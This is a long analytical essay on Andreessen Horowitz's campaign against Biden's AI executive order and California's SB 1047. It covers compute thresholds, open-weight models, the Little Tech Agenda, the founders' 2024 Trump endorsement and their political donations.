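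One way to catch them is to lower the threshold, as a16z had feared. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the company had treated 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California safety law, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. At the prices used above, a 10^25 run costs $14 million. Mistral could have paid for one in 2024, and Llama 3.1 used almost four times as much compute as the lower threshold.

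David Sacks, an investor Trump chose as his AI and crypto adviser after the 2024 election, objected in October 2026 to a draft bill with the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill, which he said Anthropic wrote, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". McCandlish thinks the change could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains models efficiently and many of them fall between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal an odd way to hurt competitors, though a company of Anthropic's size can meet a reporting requirement more easily than a startup can.

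Horowitz also said in his February 2024 interview with Axios that the government would find a compute threshold too difficult to enforce. He was partly right, because training compute is hard to check from outside. AI companies usually keep their training figures secret, and McCandlish says outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. The order partly addressed this by requiring companies to disclose the figures themselves, and reports on large clusters would have helped officials notice a big undeclared training run. Neither measure would have caught a developer that spread its training over smaller clusters and didn't report it.

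### The study of open-weight models

Horowitz's charge of capture was aimed partly at the order's approach to open source, which was mainly to request a study. In section 4.6, Biden gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report on models whose weights are widely available. The section mentions both "substantial benefits to innovation" and substantial security risks, such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.

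Nothing in the order stopped a developer from publishing model weights. The requirement that companies explain how they protected their weights fits open models badly, but a developer could have answered that it intended to give them away. Axios reported a concern that the order was a first step toward curbing open models. It could have been, since Biden asked for recommendations on regulation, but he would not have needed to ask if he had already decided to restrict open models.

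IBM, a company more than a century old, shared the suspicion. Chris Padilla, who led its government affairs team, told Fortune (2023) that raising fears about open-source innovation was "sort of a classic regulatory capture approach", and compared it to Microsoft's old campaign against free software. IBM had business reasons to support open models, but its complaint shows that the dispute over open weights was not simply between small companies and large ones.

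The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency responsible for the study, published it on July 30, 2024. The agency concluded that the available evidence did not justify restrictions on open weights but did not rule out a need for them later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. For this work, it recommended that the government do its own research and build expertise across several fields.

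Part of the agency's reasoning resembled a16z's. NTIA listed as a benefit of open weights that they "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". It also warned that they could enable deliberate misuse and make it unclear who was accountable for harm. This is more cautious than the a16z op-ed, which cited studies from Stanford and the research organization RAND as finding that open models pose no greater risk than closed ones. NTIA's policy conclusion was still close to what the firm wanted. It came 25 days after Andreessen and Horowitz published the Agenda, so they could not have taken it into account.

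### Competition, and who had access to officials

Section 5.3 of the order is about competition, which might surprise a reader who knew the order only from a16z's complaints. In it, Biden told agencies that make AI policy to use their existing powers against "concentrated control of key inputs" and against dominant firms that disadvantage competitors. Elsewhere the order identifies those inputs as chips, computing power, cloud storage and data, which large companies own and startups usually rent or buy from them.

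The order told Commerce to open its semiconductor programs to startups, and the Small Business Administration to favor AI training and assistance when awarding up to $2 million in prizes to startup accelerators. That sum would pay for less than 2% of one training run at the threshold. A pilot program would give researchers access to shared computing power and data, and Homeland Security was to clarify the immigration rules for startup founders. These measures would have helped some small companies a little, but would not have changed who could afford to build a frontier model.

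Competition enforcement had more potential, although Biden's order could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is an independent agency, to act. On January 25, 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. The companies had to comply, whereas the AI Safety Institute's tests were voluntary. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and those of Amazon and Google in Anthropic, gave the large companies undue influence or an unfair advantage.

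A year later, FTC staff published a report finding that the deals gave the cloud companies various rights over their partners, including shares of revenue, and committed the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for AI developers to switch providers and for startups to get computing power. The inquiry ended without a lawsuit, and the FTC could have opened it without Biden's encouragement. Still, the inquiry put legal demands on several of the companies that a16z accused of steering the government.

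Other critics of Big Tech thought Biden had not gone far enough. In a December 2023 letter to the White House, The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than ten allied groups praised the order but asked for further measures to stop companies such as Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon from dominating AI. Like a16z, the groups feared concentration, but they expected it to come from large companies' market power, not from regulation as a16z did.

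The firm had a stronger case when it complained about access. Le describes how Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, before the seven companies made their voluntary commitments in July. She overstates the point when she says the administration met "exclusively" with leaders of big companies, since Inflection, one of the seven, was a startup, and Cohere and Stability AI were among eight more companies that signed in September. But the largest developers had access first. They promised outside testing and better security, and the order then required reports on much the same subjects.

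This overlap is some evidence of influence, and it was convenient for the large companies because the government was asking about work they had already agreed to do. The evidence that the rule protected them is much weaker, since their smaller competitors did not have to report at all. Horowitz accepted part of the blame for his side's absence, telling Axios, "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round."

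The a16z op-ed described the same imbalance in the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up under the order in April 2024. None of its 22 members represented startups, which the firm was already calling "little tech". Biden had asked for experts from industry, universities and government, so the department could easily have included startup founders. The board could advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, but it could not write rules for developers.

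### Andreessen's verdict in January 2024

Andreessen judged the order more mildly than his partner did. On January 30, 2024, some months before the White House meetings he later described, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on stage for the best and worst things about it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, he answered that it "didn't overtly attempt to kill AI" and was "quite benign" in its direct commands. He added that officials had discussed much more hostile ideas while drafting it, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the final text.

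He objected that the order encouraged about 15 agencies to bring AI "under their purview in undefined ways". He expected a long period of confusion while they worked out which of them was in charge. The order's text supports this objection better than any of the firm's others. The order assigns AI work to more than a dozen departments and agencies, from the Treasury to Veterans Affairs. Most of these assignments end in a report or guidance, but some point toward binding rules. Section 4.3 told agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to take steps to make safety guidelines mandatory, at least in part. Section 4.4 told Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

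An executive order cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not granted, and this one repeatedly limits them to what existing law allows. But many agencies already had broad powers over particular industries. A startup that sold AI to power companies could reasonably expect new requirements. Those requirements would have depended on how its customers used the software, so no compute threshold would have exempted it.

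In the same conversation, Andreessen said that the law should regulate uses of AI, a position Perault and McCune later set out for a16z, and that existing rules mostly covered those uses. Much of what Biden asked of the agencies fits that approach. The reporting duty in section 4.2 does not, because it applied to the development of models regardless of their use, yet Andreessen complained mainly about the agencies. His complaint is consistent with his position if he expected the agencies to exceed their existing authority, and he did predict that agencies "without explicit authority in the domain" would insert themselves.

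## July 2024: the Little Tech Agenda and the endorsement of Trump

In the seven months after Horowitz promised to fund candidates, he and Andreessen combined their complaints about AI, crypto and taxes into one political program. They posted the Little Tech Agenda on July 5, 2024. Eleven days later they announced on their podcast that they were supporting Trump.

### From startups to national power

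Andreessen and Horowitz begin by arguing that the United States led the twentieth century because it was ahead in technology, wealth and military strength, each of which sustained the others. They say startups have always been the "vanguard" of American technology, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. But once a startup becomes dominant, they argue, it tries to protect its position with laws that block newer startups. If the government allows this in one market after another, technology slows, and the economy and the military weaken too. On this argument, anyone who cares about national strength should defend startups.

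The claim about startups is too strong. Two of the examples had crucial government help. NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion cargo contract in 2008, and the Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in 2010. In AI, researchers at Google, an incumbent, published the design behind ChatGPT in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, built the product. Andreessen and Horowitz acknowledge some of this. They credit long-term government investment in science and say that university, government and corporate laboratories all played key roles. Their argument would still work if startups were merely important and easy to harm.

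As evidence of decline, they correctly say that productivity, the output of an hour's work, is growing more slowly than it did before the 1970s. US productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, fast enough to double in 25 years. From 2007 to 2019 it grew by about 1.5% a year, which would take 47 years to double it. They blame regulatory capture, which is harder to support. Productivity also grew by nearly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and it seems unlikely that capture eased for a decade and then returned. Some economists think instead that growth slowed because the one-time gains from inventions such as electricity and the combustion engine ran out.

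### Six complaints, one of them about AI

Andreessen and Horowitz give six examples of a government that has become more hostile to startups:

1. Regulators use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain.
2. Regulators are getting permission to do the same to AI.
3. Regulators press banks to cut off startups and founders they disfavor.
4. Regulators punitively stop big companies from buying startups.
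5. The government favors incumbents when it buys for defense and intelligence.
6. The government has proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains, which would "absolutely kill" startups and venture capital.

The complaint about AI is one sentence in the original. Andreessen and Horowitz do not name the Biden AI order, any other AI rule, or the agencies they mean. They also don't mention safety risks, which Andreessen had dismissed at length a year earlier. The sentence fits the order's instructions to more than a dozen agencies better than it fits the reporting duty for large models. In July 2024 the complaint was mostly a prediction. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2024) described the order as aimed mainly at the government's own use of AI and at standards for industry, and noted that the United States, unlike the European Union, still had no broad AI rules.

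The Agenda also makes six proposals: regulatory reform in health care, education and housing; a manufacturing sector rebuilt around automation and AI; new defense companies that specialize in autonomy and AI; environmental reform to allow more nuclear power; more high-skilled immigration; and a government-wide effort to help US technology companies abroad. Two of these mention AI, both times as something to promote. None would change an AI rule, so the Agenda doesn't indicate what the firm wanted in place of Biden's order.

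The other complaints vary in merit, and the one about crypto has some basis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, sued Coinbase in June 2023 although it had not written rules designed for crypto exchanges. Judges disagreed about when a crypto token counts as a security, but one let most of the Coinbase case go ahead in March 2024.

There is also evidence that banks were pressured, though most of it came out later. In December 2024, a lawsuit backed by Coinbase uncovered letters in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, asked more than 20 banks to pause or hold back crypto business. The letters concern the banks' own crypto activities and do not show that the agency told banks to close particular founders' accounts.

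Mathews (2024), in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*, reports that sales of startups to larger companies had slowed considerably under Biden, and that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, had challenged several expensive deals. But interest rates had also risen sharply since 2022, which made buyers more cautious and nearly halted stock market listings. One of Mathews's examples is Adobe's abandoned $20 billion purchase of Figma, a design startup backed by a16z. Adobe blamed EU and UK regulators when it dropped the deal in December 2023. Figma listed on the stock market in July 2025 at about $19 billion, so its investors got most of the money Adobe had offered, though later, and Figma remained a competitor to Adobe.

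The complaint about defense contracts was accurate about the past. By the Pentagon's count, mergers had reduced its major aerospace and defense contractors from 51 in the 1990s to five. But Andreessen and Horowitz say the system is "more wired than ever" for incumbents, and recent events suggested otherwise. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a seven-year-old company in a16z's portfolio, as one of two builders of prototype drone aircraft. It passed over Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin.

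### Karpf's critique

Karpf published his attack on the Agenda on July 11. Besides calling "Little Tech" a cover for the firm's portfolio, he objects to what he sees as a Silicon Valley myth that geniuses in garages create everything and government only gets in the way. He adds that the two founders aren't real libertarians, because they want the government to buy from companies they own.

Some of this criticism does not match the text of the Agenda. Andreessen and Horowitz do not call themselves libertarians in it. They credit public research, and several of their proposals would have the government do more. Karpf is right that they want public money to reach their companies, but they are fairly open about it.

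Karpf also asks why decades of slow productivity growth became a problem only when venture capitalists began to worry about their investments, and says that Andreessen has no explanation. Andreessen does offer one, regulatory capture, which is weak, but Karpf does not examine it. Karpf's point about timing is better, since venture capitalists grew rich during most of the period that the Agenda describes as stagnant.

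His most serious accusation is that the firm wants to escape regulators who ask whether a product works or is a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The Agenda does not defend fraud, and someone can object to the SEC's methods and still want it to pursue fraud. But Andreessen and Horowitz complain about investigations and prosecutions without saying which were justified. They never mention FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder was convicted of fraud a year later.

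Karpf thinks so many technology leaders turned to Trump mainly because they could not stand another term of Khan at the FTC. Four days after his article appeared, Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate. Vance, a senator and former venture capitalist, had said in February that Khan was doing "a pretty good job". Andreessen and Horowitz still went ahead with their announcement the day after Trump chose him. Khan may have been one of their reasons, but they talked much more about other things.

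### The podcast of July 16: taxes and crypto

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' policies on startups, crypto, AI and taxes. The episode came out three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. Fortune reported that the two spoke for about 90 minutes and based their case mainly on taxes, AI and crypto, with taxes first.

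Andreessen called the proposed tax on unrealized gains "the final straw". Biden's Treasury Department wanted people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% of their income each year, counting as income any increase in the value of assets they had not sold. Andreessen objected that founders hold most of their wealth in shares of their own company, which are hard to sell, while the tax would be due in cash. If investors valued a founder's stake at $200 million, nearly all of it gain, the tax would be about $50 million, and the founder would have to sell a quarter of the stake to pay it. Andreessen predicted that people would take well-paid jobs at Google instead of starting companies, and that venture capital would then be "just over".

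The problem he described was real, but the Treasury had already addressed much of it. Under the proposal it described in March 2024, people with less than a fifth of their wealth in tradeable assets could exclude their other assets from the yearly calculation. In return, they would pay an extra charge of up to 10% of the gain when they sold. The founder in the example could therefore owe nothing until the sale, and then up to $20 million on top of the ordinary tax. The pension funds and endowments that invest in venture capital would not have owed the tax, because it applied only to individuals.

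Andreessen also expected the $100 million threshold to fall and the rate to rise. There is some precedent for this, since the top federal income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. But Congress has also eased taxes, raising the estate tax exemption from $675,000 in 2001 to $13.6 million in 2024. Biden had proposed versions of his tax since 2022, but Congress had not passed one. Both founders were rich enough that they might have had to pay it.

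Andreessen said that the SEC was going outside the law to crush the crypto industry case by case. The best evidence that people outside the industry shared his frustration is a measure that both chambers of Congress passed in May 2024, which would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, voted for it, but Biden vetoed it. Fortune pointed out that the podcast left out the reasons for the government's scrutiny, including the fraud at FTX. The podcast also left out venture capital firms' role in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank.

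### The podcast on AI

Andreessen told listeners that the Biden AI order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to keep prices up. He wondered whether officials were ignorant or were setting up a cartel on purpose. In Fortune's summary, the founders were alarmed that the order would regulate who could operate very powerful computers. But the order only required owners to report such machines, which does not limit supply or keep competitors out the way a cartel does. Andreessen could fairly have predicted that officials might build a licensing system on top of the reports.

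He had judged the same order much more mildly six months earlier, when he told Tyler Cowen that its direct commands were "quite benign". Nobody had amended it since. The two founders had talked to White House officials that spring, and Andreessen told podcast listeners that officials had threatened to classify areas of mathematics, a story he repeated after the election. Such a conversation would explain why he became more afraid of what officials might do next, but it would not change what the order required. He was also now arguing for a candidate, which gave him a reason to describe the order more harshly.

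Horowitz preferred Trump's view of AI because it was simple. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes him recalling Trump saying that AI is "very scary" but that America has to win, because a world in which China wins would be very bad. Horowitz said White House officials had a complicated theory and believed that only a few companies would be able to field big models.

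### The dinner at Bedminster and the platform

Trump gave them this opinion at a three-hour dinner at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey. Andreessen said on the podcast that the dinner had taken place ten days earlier, which puts it in the first week of July. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, a committee of the Republican National Committee approved a new platform on July 8, and convention delegates adopted it a week later.

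The Republican Party (2024) promised in that platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", without saying what this would require. The passage doesn't mention startups, incumbents or open-weight models. The party also promised to end the Democrats' "crackdown" on crypto and to protect people's right to hold their own digital assets. Horowitz read the AI pledge aloud on the podcast and said it sounded like a good plan.

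Techdirt, a technology policy blog very hostile to both men, asserts that Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner. The dates allow this, but it probably isn't what happened on AI, because the Associated Press reported that Trump had begun to signal soon after Biden signed the order in October 2023 that he would get rid of it. Andreessen said only that they had discussed the proposals with Trump and "confirmed" them. The dinner might have affected the wording, or reassured the founders about a promise Trump had already made.

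Techdirt also argues that the founders cared more about access to power than about policy, and some of what they said on the podcast supports this. Horowitz complained that they had tried and failed to meet Biden. He had asked at least half a dozen times for a meeting with Gary Gensler, the chair of the SEC, and had enlisted Gensler's former office mate at MIT to help. But Trump had given them dinner, and members of his family had visited Horowitz's house. On AI, however, the founders did have access to the administration. They had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the reporting scheme. Gensler's refusals may therefore explain some of their anger about crypto, but they can't explain the complaints about AI.

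The argument about incumbents had reached other Republicans by then. At a Senate hearing in July, Vance acknowledged that some uses of AI were harmful but worried about "preemptive overregulation attempts that would frankly entrench the tech incumbents". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected instead to the method. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he says that the White House should not have tried "to make AI laws by executive decree". An executive order is also easy to undo, and Trump revoked this one without a vote on his first day back in office.

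### Whether rules should wait for harm

Horowitz also opposed rules like Biden's on general grounds. He said that when something happens that needs regulation, "then we should regulate" it, and that acting earlier is a mistake. He compared early regulation to outlawing the first cars because someone may one day build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. He said the government would likewise stop AI from tutoring children because of a future sentient model, although nobody had built anything close to one. He called this thinking the precautionary principle and said it had nearly ended innovation in Europe.

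The history of cars partly supports him. From 1865 Britain limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not raise the speed limit until 1896, by which time French and German companies were selling cars. Lawmakers who write rules for a machine they have barely seen are likely to guess wrong about its dangers, and the harm is hard to notice because it consists of products that nobody makes.

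Waiting also did harm. Congress did not pass a national car safety law until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Since then the death rate per mile has fallen by about three-quarters, partly because of safer cars. Americans could at least learn from crashes and improve the rules, because no single crash was a national disaster. The reply to Horowitz is that some harms leave no chance to learn this way, because the first one is too large or cannot be undone.

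The disagreement depends on how much damage the first accident would do. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent an accident that has a 5% chance of happening in any year. Without the rule, the accident happens after about 20 years on average, so waiting for it before regulating saves about $2 billion. Waiting is the better choice if the accident does $500 million of damage, but the worse one if it does $50 billion. This assumes that lawmakers can act effectively after the first accident, which is doubtful with open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

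Medicine has examples of both approaches. In 1937 a poisonous drug killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Congress was responding to a harm that had already appeared, as Horowitz recommends. But in 1960 and 1961 the same law allowed Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, to hold back thalidomide while she asked for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

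Horowitz's analogy also exaggerates what Biden had done. The order did not outlaw any model or stop anyone from tutoring children, and none of the dangers it listed requires sentience. A closer comparison would be a rule requiring anyone who builds an exceptionally fast car to report its top speed and crash-test results to the government. Someone who wants to regulate only after problems appear should find such a rule useful, because officials cannot respond to early signs of trouble that companies don't disclose.

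Some harms that concerned the administration had already appeared. In a speech in London in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then vice president, spoke of a patient who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose partner threatens her with explicit fake photographs. By Horowitz's standard, the government could have acted on both. Time reported that the Republican pledge worried some AI experts, but Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, saw "a lot of similarity" between the AI policies of the Trump and Biden administrations.

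### Reactions among founders and investors

The announcement upset some of the people a16z claimed to speak for. Merci Grace, a former head of growth at the a16z-backed workplace messaging company Slack, wrote that she felt "betrayed that they'd trade us away for more money". Mathews found that several founders thought a16z had crossed a line, both because of the firm's importance to startups and because of what Trump had said about women and immigrants. *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a blog post that quotes and endorses an essay by Elizabeth Lopatto in The Verge, accuses the two of putting crypto and taxes ahead of mass deportations and access to contraception.

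They had said publicly that they would judge politicians on Little Tech alone. This makes the firm's behavior predictable and lets it work with both parties. It also means that nothing else a candidate does can count against him, which is what Grace and Lopatto objected to.

Anu Duggal, who runs Female Founders Fund, hosted more than 100 founders at a two-day event that started the day after the podcast, and said the subject barely came up. Sequoia Capital, one of a16z's main rivals, declined to take a side as a firm but left its partners free to do so. Bradley Tusk, a venture capitalist who planned to give to Harris, thought investors were shifting toward Trump because they had been able to sell their shares easily under him and not under Biden. He said people vote on their own experience even if neither president was responsible for it.

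Most reports said the founders had endorsed Trump, but NBC Boston wrote in October that they had made no formal endorsement. Horowitz's statement that Trump was "the right choice" is an endorsement in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether he was speaking for the firm. Chapman and Allison (2024) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* that the two men would donate to Trump's side personally, yet Horowitz later wrote to employees about the firm's "position" on the election.

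Both founders described themselves as longtime Democrats. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* says that Andreessen had always supported Democrats, and lists Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. The list omits 2012, when LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organizations, records that he gave $200,000 to Restore Our Future, the main super PAC behind the Republican nominee, Mitt Romney. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates.)

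### Where the money went

Most of the firm's political money in 2024 went to crypto. In *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, a16z's crypto division said the firm had given $47 million to the super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates by May 2024. Chapman and Allison found in federal records that a16z gave $44 million to Fairshake alone. The Federal Election Commission recorded $260 million in receipts for Fairshake in 2023 and 2024, so a16z supplied at least a sixth of it. Fairshake backs and opposes candidates of both parties according to their views on crypto. Karpf reports that it spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, two Democratic members of Congress, in their primaries.

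The founders' donation totals are easy to get wrong. When a company donates, federal forms name its owners, and some databases then list the same money again as personal gifts. a16z crypto said in August 2024 that the founders had personally given nothing to Fairshake. Chapman and Allison reported that the two were among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle, a ranking that depends on counting the firm's money as theirs.

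| Donor | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Fairshake and affiliates, to May 2024 | Crypto, both parties | $47 million |
| Andreessen | Right for America | Support for Trump | $4.5 million |
| Andreessen | Trump's campaign and the Republican Party | Support for Trump | $844,600 |
| Horowitz | Right for America | Support for Trump | $2.5 million |
| Horowitz | Black PAC | Mainly support for Harris | $2.5 million |

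Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) reports that each founder first gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a super PAC that spent most of its money in Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania. LittleSis puts Andreessen's total for the group at $4.5 million, which agrees with The Free Press. The founders' known gifts to Trump's side come to about $7.8 million, a sixth of what the firm had given to the crypto committees by May. None of the gifts in the table went to a group devoted to AI. This and Andreessen's remark about the final straw suggest that AI was one of several reasons the founders endorsed Trump, and perhaps not the main one.

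They made the first of these gifts within days of July 21, when Biden left the race and Harris took his place. Horowitz had known Harris for more than ten years. On October 4 he told employees in a letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2024) prints in full, that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant donation to entities who support the Harris Walz campaign". He gave friendship as the reason. He did not endorse her policies (Carson and McBride, 2024, *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support*).

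The letter doesn't name a recipient, but LittleSis' *Black PAC* lists a $2.5 million gift from him three days later. ProPublica's *Blackpac Independent Expenditures* shows that the group spent most of its money, about $20.8 million, supporting Harris. If this was the donation he meant, he gave her side the same amount he had given Right for America. He also told employees that his talks with Harris about technology had encouraged him, but that she had not yet said what her policy would be, and that a16z would keep its position on the election until she did.

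## Summer and autumn 2024: the campaign against California's SB 1047

While Andreessen and Horowitz were turning to Trump, their firm was fighting a bill in its home state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32–1 in May. In his order, Biden had asked developers of very large models for reports. Wiener wanted to make such developers legally responsible for trying to prevent disasters, so his bill is a harder test of the Little Tech argument.

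The "Little Tech" label was used against SB 1047 before a16z published its Agenda. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported on June 21 that the startup incubator Y Combinator had opposed the bill with a letter from more than 140 AI startup founders.

### Which models the bill covered

Both chambers passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. Its main duties applied to the developer of a "covered model", and a model could qualify in two ways:

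- A developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.
- A developer fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it adjusted the weights with additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.

The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order, but the order had no cost test. The test made little difference in 2024, when a run of that size cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would have mattered more as chips got cheaper, because below about $1.44 per chip-hour a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer have applied to it. If the price fell by three-quarters from $2, a developer could have used almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

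From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have risen or fallen with inflation. a16z had feared that federal officials would lower the threshold in Biden's order until it covered startups. The California bill largely ruled out a similar outcome under its own rules. Even if the agency had set the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a model that cost $14 million to train would have stayed exempt.

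The fine-tuning rule was also hard to trigger by accident. Reaching its threshold would have taken almost four-fifths of the computation that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, at a cost of about $42 million. A startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an open model for its customers would not have become a "developer" under the bill.

### What developers had to do, and who could sue them

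Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down any copies the developer controlled, and write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test for "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm did not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

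Before release, the developer had to test the model, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Afterward it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to publish its protocol and the audits, with some redactions. No one needed a license, but the bill, unlike Biden's order, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

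The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, but could seek a civil penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $14 million and $42 million if the computing power cost $139 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to order a developer to comply before anyone had been hurt. Cloud companies that failed to check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model faced smaller fines, of at most $50,000 for a first violation.

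In a public letter of July 1, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. This understated the attorney general's power under the bill, which also included seeking court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that this power survived later amendments that narrowed enforcement.

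### Startups and prison

*What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024) made a16z's first detailed case against the bill on June 19. Midha, a general partner at the firm, called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that large companies have armies of lawyers and small ones do not. He also said that it had blindsided founders and investors. Wiener replied that he had published an outline in September 2023 and asked Y Combinator for comments that year, and that neither a16z nor Y Combinator had yet sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

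Wiener's answer on startups was the bill's $100 million test. In a letter of August 2, a16z (2024) called this test "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several of its own, had raised more than $100 million to train models. But the test counted only spending on computing power for a single model, so a company's total funding is a poor guide to whether the bill would have covered it. A startup that raises $150 million also has to pay salaries, buy data and serve its customers.

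In the letter, the firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning, but the firm compared it with the computation used to train models from scratch. None of the three models, which belonged to Google, Meta and OpenAI, was known to have reached 10^26 operations.

Midha made a similar mistake about progress in algorithms. He argued that models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match the best models of 2024, so the threshold would cover many more models. Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let capable models stay below the threshold. His interviewer added that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. A G4 performed about a billion operations per second and would have needed roughly three billion years to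 reach 10^26. The comparison fits the export controls of the 1990s, which limited a computer's speed.

The most alarming claim, made in Y Combinator's letter, was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) traces this to a provision, later removed, that made developers guilty of perjury if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener answered, correctly, that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not a crime. Lovely also calls Y Combinator's claim "flatly untrue".

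a16z's own statements were more careful, though not by much. Its June post correctly said that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could lead to a perjury charge, but Midha went on to say that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. The August letter had a better argument. Executives would have had to swear to the size of risks that nobody can measure, and their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less useful. This is a sensible criticism of how the bill used perjury, but it doesn't show that an honest founder could go to prison.

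### Open weights, and models versus uses

Midha also said that developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the hazards the bill listed. At the time, the bill required only "reasonable assurance", and a16z's August letter quotes the bill's explanation that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

The objection about open models was stronger. A developer has little control over weights it has published, yet SB 1047 would have required it to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause critical harm. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports critics' fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing weights. The $100 million test would not have protected startups that rely on open weights from losing access to new releases.

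Meta itself encouraged the fear in June, when it told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Companies often exaggerate such threats, but a16z could point out that Meta had just decided to withhold a new Llama model from the European Union because of rules there. Llama 3.1 was too small for the bill to cover, so the danger was to later Llama models.

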